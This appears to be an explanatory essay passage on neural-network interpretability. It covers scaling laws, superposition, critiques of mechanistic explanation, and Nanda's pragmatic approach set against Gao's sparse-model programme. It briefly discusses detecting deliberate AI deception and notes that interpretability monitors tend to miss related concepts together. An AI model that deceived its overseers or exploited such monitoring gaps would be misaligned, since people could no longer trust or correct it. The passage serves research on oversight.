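Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for compact principles in how networks learn rather than in the finished weights. Explanations based on such principles appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish these from mechanistic explanations, which trace each step from cause to effect without gaps. We can apply a law to a network that nobody has looked inside.

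The limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter found by Morris and colleagues is a law of this kind. We can use it to predict how much random data a similar model can memorise from the model's size and type, without knowing how the model stores anything.

The theory of superposition also explains something about real models whose features nobody has listed. If a layer has m activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√m. Errors that depend on the square of the interference are therefore proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width of the network should halve this part of the loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the 2025 study with the 1,000-feature toy model, found that the loss of several families of open language models falls with width in roughly this way.

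Laws like these can't explain how a particular network works. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition got every new sum right, but only some arranged the numbers in circles. A law that predicts accuracy would make the same prediction for all of them. The width law predicts an average over a large amount of text, so it doesn't help with any single prompt.

Knowing how a network was trained can provide a guarantee that would be very hard to get from its weights. If someone chooses a random 40-bit password after training has finished, the weights can't contain any information about it. On any context written without knowledge of the password, the model's probabilities for all the possible passwords add up to at most 1, so the right one gets at most 2⁻⁴⁰ on average, or about one in a trillion. This holds for every network, however complicated. The guarantee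 doesn't cover a password that was in the training data, or one that a user or a file puts into the context.

### Whether people could understand everything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic research depends on an unproven conjecture, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has implicit explanatory knowledge, such as a network that has learned to generalise. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which can't be translated into any terms people understand.

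They give no argument that the principle is true and leave its exact definition to later work. Whether the principle is true or interesting depends on that definition. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out any forward pass by hand, so if following every step counted as understanding, the strong form would be true but uninteresting. If understanding meant keeping the whole account in mind, a network with a million memorised facts would refute the strong form, unless such facts don't count as explanatory knowledge. The weak form also needs a way to measure "most", and different measures can give different answers. The J-space described in the last section accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in a model's activations but has a large effect on what the model reports.

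One possible test is to teach people a concept taken from a network and see whether they then predict the network's behaviour on new inputs better than people who weren't taught it. Repeated success with concepts important to the network's behaviour would support the weak form. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a better teacher might succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead mechanistic researchers to consider working on something else.

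Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules can't capture. In his proof, he first supposes that such rules could explain a language model completely. They would then amount to an *expert system*, a type of program popular in the 1980s that followed rules written down from interviews with experts. But language models are much more capable than expert systems, so no such rules can exist.

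The proof relies on a flawed comparison. Language models are better than the expert systems people managed to build, but that is not evidence about every possible set of rules. Engineers in the 1980s had no trained networks to extract rules from. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that no set of rules covers everything a model does. Rules might still cover many of its valuable abilities.

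Cheng also argues that a language model can't explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem as proof that a sufficiently complex system can't fully describe itself. The theorem limits which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove. It does not prevent self-description, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code. More plausibly, Cheng argues that experts often can't put their skill into words. A readable set of rules that matched a language model at something expert systems never did well, such as open conversation, would refute his thesis. He thinks partial interpretability is valuable, but for safety he would rely on limiting what AI systems are permitted to do.

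Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. Similarly, few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model could probably be much smaller and more efficient.

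A complete explanation of a model probably can't fit in a paragraph, since the facts stored in the model alone take up far more room. But even a short explanation need not lead to an efficient model. A short program can completely describe perfect play in Go, yet it would take an enormous amount of time to choose a move. And an explanation that covers a model's methods but not its facts could not replace the model.

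Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is harder to answer. A simplified account leaves out unusual cases, and the danger often lies in those cases. They prefer *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks has worked on himself. It reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits, but it also simplifies and so can miss unusual cases too. Researchers can sometimes use a mechanistic account to predict such cases, as they did with the bracket circuit and long lists. More predictions like that one, in larger models and on matters of safety, would count against the view that the mechanistic approach has produced almost nothing useful.

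### The ambitious and the pragmatic

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He says the hope of fully understanding a model ["hasn't really panned out"].

In a July 2025 interview, he also said that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give robust guarantees.

In December 2025, Nanda explained why his team had turned from reverse-engineering to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. It also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering or probing the model, or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new methods only if these fail.

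Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview describes a more modest aim than complete interpretation, which is to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safeguards to fill the gaps. If each concept had a 10% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, all four concepts in a harmful plan would go unnoticed only once in 10,000 times. But Engels and Smith found that sparse autoencoders of different sizes mostly fail on the same contexts, so tools may well miss related concepts together.

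Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will reward the wrong research. One commenter on the Alignment Forum points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but have to beat them on the same tasks. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they lead to understanding.

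Leo Gao's team at OpenAI has kept the more ambitious aim. In a forum post about the sparse models, Gao emphasises that their circuits are not tied to a single prompt, go down to individual neurons, and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. The attribution graphs in the last section, by contrast, describe one prompt at a time and leave attention unexplained. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he justifies the "terrible cost" of training such models by arguing that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure that features have few interactions and don't interfere with one another.

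Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then look for the same kinds of circuit in leading models. Using bridges to study a dense model on one narrow subject, such as deception, would take less compute. They admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Sparse training may also be unnecessary for some of this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of it as sparse autoencoder features do, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. A sparse circuit can still be hard to read if each of its neurons has several meanings.

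A readable model as capable as GPT-3 would give Nanda's team a strong reason to return to reverse-engineering, particularly if its circuits passed Drori's tests and predicted mistakes in dense models. If circuits for the same simple tasks kept growing as sparse models became more capable, Gao's plan would look much less promising. The pragmatic approach has a different weakness, which is that a tool can do well on a proxy task but fail on the problem that task represents. For rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, researchers may have few real cases on which to test whether a tool works.
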